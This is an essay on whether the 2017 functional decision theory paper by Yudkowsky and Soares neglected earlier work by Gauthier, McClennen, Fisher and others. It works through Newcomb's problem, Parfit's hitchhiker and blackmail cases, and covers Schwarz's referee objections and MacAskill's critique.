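# Does the Functional Decision Theory Paper Neglect Earlier Decision Theory?

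## What functional decision theory says and what its authors claim is new

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Most versions use expected utility as their standard. For each outcome an act might have, the agent multiplies its utility, a number for how much she values it, by its probability, and then adds up the results. She should pick the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a careless student to show why the probabilities have to depend on the act. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether or not he is going to pass, forgetting that studying makes passing more likely. Philosophers disagree about how the probabilities should depend on the act, because an act can raise the probability of an outcome either by helping to bring it about or merely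 by being evidence for it.

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a paper that rejects both established ways of handling this and proposes functional decision theory (FDT) instead. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, quotes the subtitle, "A new theory of instrumental rationality", meaning a new account of how to choose well given one's goals. Not everyone agreed that the theory was new. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) published the objections he had made as a referee, including that the paper had left out close predecessors.

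### Newcomb's problem and the two older theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Before the choice, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone.

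According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had done. If she learns that she took only B, it is 99% likely that B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learns that she took both boxes, it is 99% likely that B is empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and she therefore takes only B.

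According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should pick the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Her choice can't change what is already in B. If she thinks B is full with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so B is usually empty.

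Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers get richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can even concede that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition, or standing tendency, to one-box, but they still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational.

The smoking lesion is an awkward case for EDT. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Abstaining would be evidence of not having the lesion, but would do nothing to prevent it. In the usual account, an EDT agent abstains anyway, while a CDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is badly confused because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires, and they include it mainly for historical reasons. It matters here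 because they want a theory that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this case.

### Intervening on the function

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, which holds when two systems' behaviour depends on the output of the same function. They count causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe copies down a calculator's result, what the scribe writes depends on that result both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not qualify. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the Tokyo one's colour.

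The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles the second calculator. To predict the agent reliably she must somehow work out what the agent's way of deciding will produce, so her prediction and the agent's act both depend on one function. According to FDT, an agent should pick the output of her decision function that would lead to the best outcome wherever that function is computed or predicted. The paper's equation (4) puts this as follows:

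$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

*P* is the agent's probability distribution (her degrees of belief), *G* is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, and *x* is what she has observed. *a* ranges over 𝒜, the set of acts open to her. *V* is the utility of the outcome, and 𝔼 is its expected value. "argmax" picks the *a* that makes the expression after it largest. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. Here the variable is the output of the agent's decision procedure, given her beliefs, her graph and her observations. The underlining marks a name for that output in her model of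 the world, and she can use the name before she knows the value.

The corresponding equation for CDT is

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P, G, x) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act} = a), \mathrm{Obs} = x\right)$$

A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act and leaves everything upstream of it, including the prediction, unchanged, whereas an FDT agent sets the output of the function, and both the act and the prediction are downstream of that output. Soares and Levinstein (2017) use the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action" for this approach in a companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

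In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" means that the agent takes one box and the probability that B is full becomes 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" makes that probability 0.01, for an expected $11,000. The agent only refuses to imagine her decision changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same. She doesn't need to believe that her choice sends a signal back in time. EDT gives the same figures by a different route, but the two theories differ on the smoking lesion. The FDT agent smokes because no arrow runs from her decision function to her cancer.

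A function's output for a given input is a matter of logic, so under FDT an agent who in fact one-boxes has to consider what would follow if her function had given an output it could not possibly give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Equation (4) avoids the difficulty by taking the graph as given. Schwarz wonders why they rely on such reasoning at all, since the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who picks a certain option, which is an ordinary supposition that might be true.

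### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

FDT agrees with EDT about the boxes and with CDT about the cigarettes, but it disagrees with both in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she reaches the city?

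A CDT agent keeps the money, since paying can no longer cause anything good. An EDT agent also keeps it, because she already knows she is in the city, and learning that she is $1,000 poorer would be bad news. In the desert, both can foresee that they won't pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them there.

If the driver judges payers and non-payers correctly 99% of the time, an agent disposed to pay gets her lift in 99 cases out of 100 and pays $1,000, and in the remaining case she loses $1,000,000. Her expected cost is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. An agent disposed not to pay rides free once in 100 cases and otherwise loses the million, so her expected cost is $990,000. The FDT agent makes this comparison even at the cash machine, because the driver's judgement depended on what her decision function outputs in that situation, and so she pays.

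Most people find this verdict easy to accept, but many of them balk at FDT's verdict in a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. In this version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor filled B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. CDT and EDT agents take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The FDT agent takes only B. Assume that anyone who finds B empty will at least take the $1,000 in A. If the agent's function outputs "one box" on seeing two full boxes, the agent's expected winnings are $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. If it outputs "two boxes", they are $11,000, because B would then most likely have been empty.

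Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and the arithmetic supports this. Subtracting $1,000 from every payoff in the box problem gives the payoffs in the hitchhiker problem, with rescue worth $1,000,000. The agent ends up with $999,000 if she pays, $1,000,000 if she is rescued and doesn't pay, and nothing if the driver leaves her. In both problems, the disposition to give up the $1,000 does better by $979,010. This may not settle what to do in front of two full boxes. Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation in that case "insane", though he grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

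The transparent boxes show another difference between the two equations. A CDT agent who sees the million conditions on it, so she drops every possibility in which B is empty. An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, the one for the input "both boxes full", but she still counts the possibility that B is empty when she works out what that output is worth. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would prefer her to choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. They think the change matters only in certain problems with several agents.

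FDT sometimes recommends giving in to a threat. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information whose release would cost the agent $1,000,000, and sends the demand only when she predicts that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, an agent disposed to refuse loses $900 on average, while one disposed to pay loses $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the FDT agent pays.

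| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |

### Verdicts, rule and dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares claim outright that FDT is new. They call it "an entirely new decision theory" in their overview and "a genuinely novel theory" in their conclusion. They describe their contribution as one simple rule that gives what they consider the right answer in all of these cases, together with a new way of working out what would have happened had the agent decided differently. In the companion paper, Soares and Levinstein also call FDT "genuinely new", on the grounds that its verdicts differ from both CDT's and EDT's. The journal version, *Cheating Death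 in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), still presents "a novel decision theory".

By 2017 the idea had been around in Yudkowsky and Soares's own circle for eight years. It developed most directly from the updateless decision theory that grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum Less Wrong, and from the timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Dai's agent picks the output of her own algorithm by its logical consequences, without separately updating on what she has seen. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge these sources, along with some earlier work by philosophers, so "new" has to mean new relative to what existed outside the circle. Even then, it could refer to the verdicts on cases, the rule that yields them, or the account of what depends on a decision.

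The individual verdicts are old. Evidentialists had long endorsed one-boxing, causalists had long endorsed smoking, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people think a rational hitchhiker pays. If anything about the verdicts is original, it is that a single theory gives all of those in the last column of the table. Soares and Levinstein's argument concerns only the verdicts, and it is weaker than it looks because it shows that FDT differs from CDT and EDT, but not that it was the first theory to give this set of verdicts.

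Two theories can agree on every case in the table but reach their answers by different rules. An FDT agent evaluates the possible outputs of her decision function and then acts on the best one. Someone else might evaluate dispositions, or plans made in advance, and judge an act rational if it follows from the best one. Any such rule needs a reason to judge the act this way. The causalist denies that there is one, and so recommends the disposition to one-box but condemns the act. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason, arguing that if it would be rational to bind oneself beforehand to leave the $1,000, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had.

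In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary causal story can explain why the prediction varies with the choice, because the agent's disposition existed before the prediction and helped cause it. That story is unavailable when two psychological twins in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One twin's disposition has no influence on the other's choice, so a CDT agent defects. An FDT agent cooperates because she reasons that her twin is running the same function and will get the same output. Subjunctive dependence links the two choices here, which a disposition's causal effects could not do. Soares and Levinstein note that a real twin or predictor may run only an approximation of the agent's procedure, so the theory needs a measure of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary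 together, and nobody has yet supplied one.

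## The charge, the paper's citations and the replies

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the manuscript had already gone through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. He does not normally publish his reports. He explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to show why their theory had difficulty gaining acceptance among philosophers.

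He expects a paper to make a significant point, make it clearly, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard. He attributes the rejection mainly to a presentation "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", and does not present the treatment of the literature as the decisive fault. He adds that highly ranked journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

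The charge of neglect is the fifth of six complaints that Schwarz reproduces from his report, and it is three sentences long. He writes that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals. One is the "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" of the philosopher Justin Fisher, who judges acts by the dispositions behind them. The other is David Gauthier's view, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed. Cases like blackmail and the twins' dilemma motivated both. "Neither is mentioned", Schwarz adds, and asks for an explanation of how FDT relates to them.

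This request is modest, since Schwarz neither accuses anyone of borrowing nor claims that FDT adds nothing to Fisher or Gauthier. He also does not mention three other philosophers with related proposals. Edward McClennen defended sticking to plans adopted earlier, Wolfgang Spohn extended CDT so that it recommends one-boxing, and Christopher Meacham examined the rule of acting on the policy that looked best at the outset.

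### What the paper cites

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) acknowledge predecessors in both posted versions of *Functional Decision Theory*, from October 2017 and May 2018. They write that "Ideas reminiscent of FDT have been explored by many" and name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier, along with Dai, Drescher and Yudkowsky's own earlier work. They describe their contribution as "a single simple decision rule" that lets an agent outperform both CDT and EDT in a principled way. They don't explain at that point why the rules of Spohn, Meacham or Gauthier would not count as simple or principled, and none of the paper's ten sections deals with related work. A reader who doesn't already know the six works can't tell which of them anticipated FDT's verdicts and which came close to the rule itself.

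Schwarz's complaint, taken literally, is correct for this text too. The bibliography includes Gauthier's article "Assure and Threaten" (1994) but not *Morals by Agreement*. It omits Fisher and lists McClennen only as an editor of the volume containing a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

Schwarz, however, read a slightly different version of the paper from the public one. He quotes a sentence from his copy about "fair" dilemmas, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The public version has only "behavior" and phrases the rest differently. It is unclear from his post whether his copy lacked the acknowledgement or included it and he meant exactly the two works he named. Either way, the public version does not explain how FDT relates to Fisher's theory or to *Morals by Agreement*.

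Yudkowsky and Soares come close to such a comparison when they discuss a variant they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if she made her decisions with a different function. She considers a set of candidate functions and makes the choice given by whichever would have served her best, which is close to picking the best disposition. They reply that this is no easier, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem is predicting the agent's actual function, so she still has to imagine that function behaving as it cannot. They do not attribute FDT′ to anyone. Their argument may also fail to apply to a theory that evaluates dispositions by their ordinary effects, since a predictor who had met an agent with a different disposition would have made a different prediction.

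Schwarz's sixth complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that the case against the older theories is "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". He objects that defenders of EDT such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have already answered the medical examples by arguing that the cases would have to be highly unusual. He also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares mention only Pearl's formulation of CDT, which Schwarz considers comparatively sketchy, and ignore almost all of the detailed ones. He expected them to discuss those of David Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms.

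This is too harsh as a description of the public text. Yudkowsky and Soares cite all three and explain that they use Pearl's graphs because these are easy to formalize. Any version of CDT that treats the act as causally independent of the prediction, they argue, will give the same results. They also work through Joyce's 2012 version in a case called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. A CDT agent who expects to stay has reason to flee, and once she expects to flee she has reason to stay. Joyce's procedure ends the cycle where both options look equally good. If *p* is her probability of staying, and so also of Death's being in Damascus, this happens when

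$$(1-p) \times 1{,}000{,}000 = p \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000,$$

which gives *p* = 0.5005. She now acts as though she had about an even chance of surviving, although she knows that she has none. Offered a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, she won't pay even $1 for it.

So the paper engages with at least one of the detailed formulations. But Schwarz has a point about originality, because Yudkowsky and Soares note that Ahmed had raised similar concerns. Their bibliography includes Ahmed's book on EDT but nothing by Price.

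Another of Schwarz's complaints bears on whether FDT is new. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a formula for expected utility from Gibbard and Harper, which weights each outcome's utility by the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent did the act. They treat EDT, CDT and FDT as three interpretations of that "if". Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT would then be a special case of CDT as several of CDT's founders understood it, since they too evaluate an act by what would be the case if the agent did it, and that FDT would add only an odd opinion about what would be the case.

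Schwarz then shows that FDT cannot be this. In the blackmail case, refusing does well because an agent who refuses would probably not have received a demand. Under FDT, refusal therefore gets credit for scenarios in which she has nothing to refuse. Supposing that she refused, in the ordinary sense, doesn't cover those scenarios. She has to suppose something about the output of FDT rather than about her act, and Schwarz recommends saying so throughout. He thinks the resulting theory is wrong, but on his argument FDT differs more from CDT than it does on the formula.

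### Schwarz's later list and MIRI's earlier one

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz cites the philosophers missing from the 2018 post. He starts with binding, which means fixing one's later act in advance so that no fresh decision takes place. He takes the term from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004). He cites McClennen for the view that this ability would protect some agents from sure losses over a series of choices. He cites Spohn as endorsing the suggestion that everyone should bind themselves to one-box, even if they have no idea whether they will ever meet the predictor.

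An agent who has bound herself acts blindly. Schwarz points out that she could instead deliberate by asking which acts successful agents are disposed to perform. According to him, this leads to a family of theories that includes Fisher's, FDT and the cohesive theory that Meacham considers. In the post, Schwarz presents McClennen and Spohn as advocates of binding rather than as members of this family, and he does not mention Gauthier. Fisher is the only one of these philosophers whom Schwarz names both times, but his paper is also the most excusable one to miss, since Schwarz's own reference list gives no date or publisher for it.

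Schwarz objects to being disposed to one-box, using a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she judges that the agent would two-box in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone sensibly takes both boxes here, but those who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had described almost the same case in 2017, in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They set it aside because it punishes agents in one problem for what they would do in another. Schwarz can't see why that is less fair than the original problem, where the demon also rewards a disposition.

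FDT doesn't fit the family perfectly, as an example from Schwarz's own 2018 report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, shows. An agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would much rather exist miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, she would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz presents this as an absurdity. The example also shows how FDT differs from Fisher's and Gauthier's theories, because a theory based only on the effects of her own dispositions would leave out her father's decision.

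By 2015, two years before the FDT paper, MIRI had published a more exact account of who had thought of what. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) that they later extended, identifies two ideas behind Dai's updateless decision theory. The first is policy selection, which means choosing the best policy and then applying it to what one sees. They write that this idea follows Gauthier's 1994 article, that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem, and that Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. The second is to vary the output of the agent's algorithm instead of her physical act, an idea they credit Yudkowsky and Spohn with discovering independently.

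They use blackmail to explain why policy selection is not enough. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost her and an artificial stock trader at least $150 million each, unless the trader pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she is confident of being paid. A trader that selects policies by their causal effects will refuse to pay, so she doesn't release the virus. But suppose she bases her prediction on a copy of the trader's original code, which she obtained earlier. Nothing the trader does now affects the copy, so the trader pays. To refuse, it has to treat its decision as also determining what the copied code does.

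If Soares and Fallenstein are right, both ideas had a counterpart in academic philosophy, and Dai's contribution in 2009 was to put them together. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Soares and Fallenstein's report for the blackmail problem and for CDT's instability under self-modification, not for these credits. Their own overview replaces the specific credits with a list of "reminiscent" ideas and omits Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. The table compares the four texts. Its last column covers only the passages where Soares and Fallenstein give credit for the two ideas.

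| Earlier work | *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) | Schwarz (2022) | Yudkowsky and Soares | Soares and Fallenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, *Morals by Agreement* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gauthier, "Assure and Threaten" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| McClennen | No | Yes | Only as an editor | No |
| Fisher | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne | No | Yes | No | Yes |
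| Spohn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meacham | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Soares therefore knew at least some of the philosophical background well and had already explained part of it in print. The FDT paper's fault looks more like covering earlier work too briefly than being ignorant of it, except perhaps for Fisher and McClennen.

### MacAskill's objection and Demski's answer

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill also criticizes FDT for passing over academic work. He names none of the philosophers in the table, and warns that his own note is "lacking in appropriate references". His complaint is that the FDT paper leaves out a distinction moral philosophers commonly draw between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player also needs practical rules, such as not bringing the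 queen out too early. Likewise, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that maximizes wellbeing, while advising people to follow simpler rules like almost never lying.

MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by what FDT agents earn, average results over repeated trials, results in "fair" problems, and results in possible worlds other than the agent's own. He thinks they are most often asking which theory would give an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she followed it. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts directly, so he concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" and that it makes little sense to present the three as rivals.

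The FDT paper gives him some grounds for this. Yudkowsky and Soares offer "the normative principle for action" in their abstract, which sounds like a criterion, but their main argument is that agents who follow FDT end up richer. They need a further premise to get from the best kind of agent to the right act. Gauthier had argued for such a step, from rational dispositions to the acts that express them, so the failure to discuss his book somewhat weakens the paper's argument as well as its scholarship.

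MacAskill prefers global CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, dispositions and anything else we evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is then the right act, but the right disposition may be to cooperate, for example if the player will play again or if others can read her character. This generalizes what causalists already said about Newcomb's problem, and it would account for much of FDT's appeal without a new theory. However, it gives psychological twins in separate rooms no reason to cooperate or to be disposed to cooperate.

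MacAskill also doubts that FDT is complete enough to count as a new theory. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She may predict well without running anything like the agent's algorithm. Without an account of subjunctive dependence, nobody can say whether her prediction depends on the agent's decision in the relevant sense, so he calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

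Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had seen a draft, replied in the comments below *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He answered the promissory note objection by saying that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given. He suggested that FDT evaluates the algorithm's output for given inputs. He denied that distinguishing between acts, policies and procedures defeats the theory, because he thought the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should in turn select the best acts. He agreed that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not specifying a setting in which "fair" has an exact meaning.

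Demski's most important concession was that FDT, as he understood it, was an umbrella term for decision theories in MIRI's style, and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. His concrete example was updateless decision theory, whose standard of success is expected utility under the agent's own prior. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that FDT is indeterminate, but it makes the claim that FDT is new harder to sustain. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that their contribution was a single rule, which an umbrella term is not, and the best-specified theory under the term dates from 2009.

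Nobody mentions Fisher or Gauthier in that discussion or in the January 2019 comments on the Less Wrong page *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, so neither page contains an answer to Schwarz's fifth complaint from Yudkowsky, Soares or anyone else. One of the January 2019 commenters quotes Schwarz's standard about the literature but concludes only that the presentation and arguments were not good enough for a top journal. Most of the others defend FDT's verdict on blackmail.

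The best-known of these defences, by a user called dxu, attacks the assumption that how an agent got into a situation is irrelevant to what she should do in it. According to dxu, "mainstream academic philosophers are nearly incapable of recognizing it as an assumption". That is hard to reconcile with the history Soares and Fallenstein had given, in which Gauthier recommended choosing whole policies in 1994. Another participant in the Less Wrong discussion thought it premature to blame philosophers' rigidity when the paper had not stated its own assumptions.

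In a March 2019 comment on Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader proposed another predecessor, the philosopher John Leslie's "Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw", published in *Mind* in 1991. In Leslie's example, someone who has a perfect clone and kills a bird with a stone thereby ensures that the clone kills one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and applies it to Newcomb's problem. The article is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of subjunctive dependence than to a theory of dispositions. It is not in their bibliography.

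## Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher on dispositions and plans

Thomas Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who sees why people make agreements but not why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) answers the Foole by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for herself. A constrained maximizer passes up some advantages to cooperate on fair terms with people who share her disposition. Gauthier argues that constrained maximizers can expect to do better. He concludes that their disposition is the rational one, and that keeping an agreement because of it is rational even when breaking the agreement would bring a greater benefit.

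### When constraint pays

The argument depends on how well people can read each other. Gauthier assumes that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. In a prisoner's dilemma, let an agent get 1 if she defects against a cooperator, *u″* if both cooperate, *u′* if both defect, and 0 if she cooperates with a defector, where 1 > *u″* > *u′* > 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population and *p* the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer wrongly trusts a straightforward one, who takes advantage of her. Everyone else she meets leaves her with *u′*, so her expected utility is

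$$u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)qu'.$$

A straightforward maximizer gets *u′* except when she manages to exploit someone, which gives her

$$u' + rq(1-u').$$

The constrained maximizer does better exactly when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)u'}{r(u''-u')}.$$

If *u′* is 1/3, *u″* is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers expect more than straightforward ones only if *p* is more than three times *q*. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, constrained maximizers expect about 0.43 and straightforward ones 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, straightforward maximizers do better, expecting 0.47 against 0.40. Constraint is also harder to justify where it is rare. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, *p* has to be more than eleven times *q*.

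This theory shares several verdicts with FDT. A constrained maximizer pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and she cooperates with her psychological twin, whom she can expect to share her disposition. The rule is also similar, since Gauthier evaluates something more general than the single act and then judges the act by it. But his argument relies only on causal dependence, because *p* and *q* measure how well other people detect a disposition she already has. The first fraction in the condition is always greater than 1, so constraint can be the better disposition only if *p* exceeds *q*. If people could not detect each other's dispositions at all, straightforward maximization would be better, and a straightforward maximizer would defect even against her twin. An FDT agent would still cooperate, because the twins run the same function whether or not anyone can detect it.

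Another weakness, according to Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994), is that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Franssen argues that when two rational actors each choose a disposition with the other in mind, both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. Subjunctive dependence would help here, at least for agents who share a decision function, since neither could choose constraint without the other doing so too.

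### Gauthier's test for plans

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the article that the FDT paper cites, Gauthier had moved from dispositions to plans. He describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would each do better if they harvested both crops together. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to retire to Florida, so she will gain nothing by returning her neighbour's help. If she believes that next week she will have sufficient reason not to help him, she cannot sincerely assure him that she will. Because he is a good judge of sincerity, she harvests alone.

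Gauthier proposes a test for the agent to apply when the time comes to act. She estimates how well her life can go if she keeps her commitment, and how well it would have gone if she had never made one. If the first estimate is at least as high as the second, she should keep the commitment. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best. Helping the neighbour passes, because a shared harvest followed by a week's work is better than harvesting alone. An offer of $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 can also pass, if buying it at $100 is better than not buying it. A promise to meet someone fails if the person who made it forgot that she needed the time to prepare for an important interview.

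Gauthier applies the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A donor will pay an agent a million dollars tonight if he believes that she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and nothing she does tomorrow can affect the payment. Gauthier says that she should form the intention and then drink. He points out that she would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if the donor accepted this as proof that she would drink. Making up her mind gets her the same million without the unpleasant night. Gauthier made this argument 23 years before Yudkowsky and Soares used a similar one about binding for the transparent boxes.

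However, Gauthier's agent must actually have made up her mind beforehand. Suppose she sees two full transparent boxes. If she resolved to leave the $1,000 before the predictor examined her, she compares the $1,000,000 she gets by keeping her resolution with the $1,000 she would probably have got without it, and she leaves the $1,000. If she never thought about the matter, no commitment restricts her choice and she takes both boxes, whereas an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in either case.

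The disagreement over threats is larger. Suppose two farmers maintain a lane together, and one proposes to stop, knowing that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. She threatens to let it go to ruin if he stops. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, she loses the lane, which is worse for her than if she had made no threat and maintained it alone. Gauthier concludes that she should not carry out the threat and, since she can foresee this, that she cannot sincerely make it. He admits that this result is embarrassing for him, because he had earlier defended nuclear deterrence.

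Gauthier's test also applies to an agent who has resolved never to pay blackmailers and receives a demand anyway. Refusing will now leave her far worse off than if she had never made the resolution and had paid. By Gauthier's test she should pay, whereas under FDT she should refuse if the blackmailer is a good enough predictor.

Gauthier had previously held that it is rational to carry out a commitment if it was rational to make it and things have turned out as one foresaw they might. He gave this up because an agent whose threat fails learns that making it was not in fact to her advantage. FDT is closer to the view he abandoned, as one of his examples, with numbers, shows. Mutual help with the harvest will be worth 8 to the agent with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, and she will find out which only after her neighbour has helped her. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to her.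 The neighbour gets 10 if both help, 0 if only he does, and 9 if neither does. A promise to help only in the favourable case is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he turns it down.

An unconditional promise would get her neighbour's help and be worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her. But if she is unlucky, keeping it leaves her with nothing instead of 5 and so fails the 1994 test. She therefore can't sincerely make the promise, and she settles for 5. An FDT agent whom the neighbour can predict reliably keeps the promise even when she is unlucky, so she can expect 6.4.

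Gauthier narrows the gap by allowing for policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. When it considers a costly act of retaliation, it should ask whether it is better off than if it had never had the policy, and past benefits may outweigh the present cost. MacIntosh (2022) describes the 1994 theory as endorsing only assurances, which is right about single threats but omits this extension. Gauthier also mentions, without developing the idea, that "threat resistance" may be the rational policy towards people who make threats. An agent with this policy would refuse a blackmailer only as long as the policy had saved her, or could be expected to save her, more than she would lose by this refusal. Gauthier still rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the agent if they failed, because no policy could make up for carrying one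 out. An FDT agent would carry out even a threat of this kind if failure had been unlikely enough beforehand.

### Resolute choice

McClennen was working on the same problem. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009, first published in 1988) examines Gauthier's claim that a cooperative disposition can be rational. McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which Gauthier calls "groundbreaking", distinguishes three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon.

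Suppose that in the afternoon an agent most wants to go to a party and leave early. Her second choice is to stay at home, and her last is to go and stay late. She knows that once she is there she will most want to stay late, but will still prefer leaving early to having missed the party. A myopic chooser goes, intending to leave early, and stays late. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and stays at home. A resolute chooser goes and leaves early because that was her plan. She does better than the sophisticated chooser by both her afternoon preferences and her preferences at the party.

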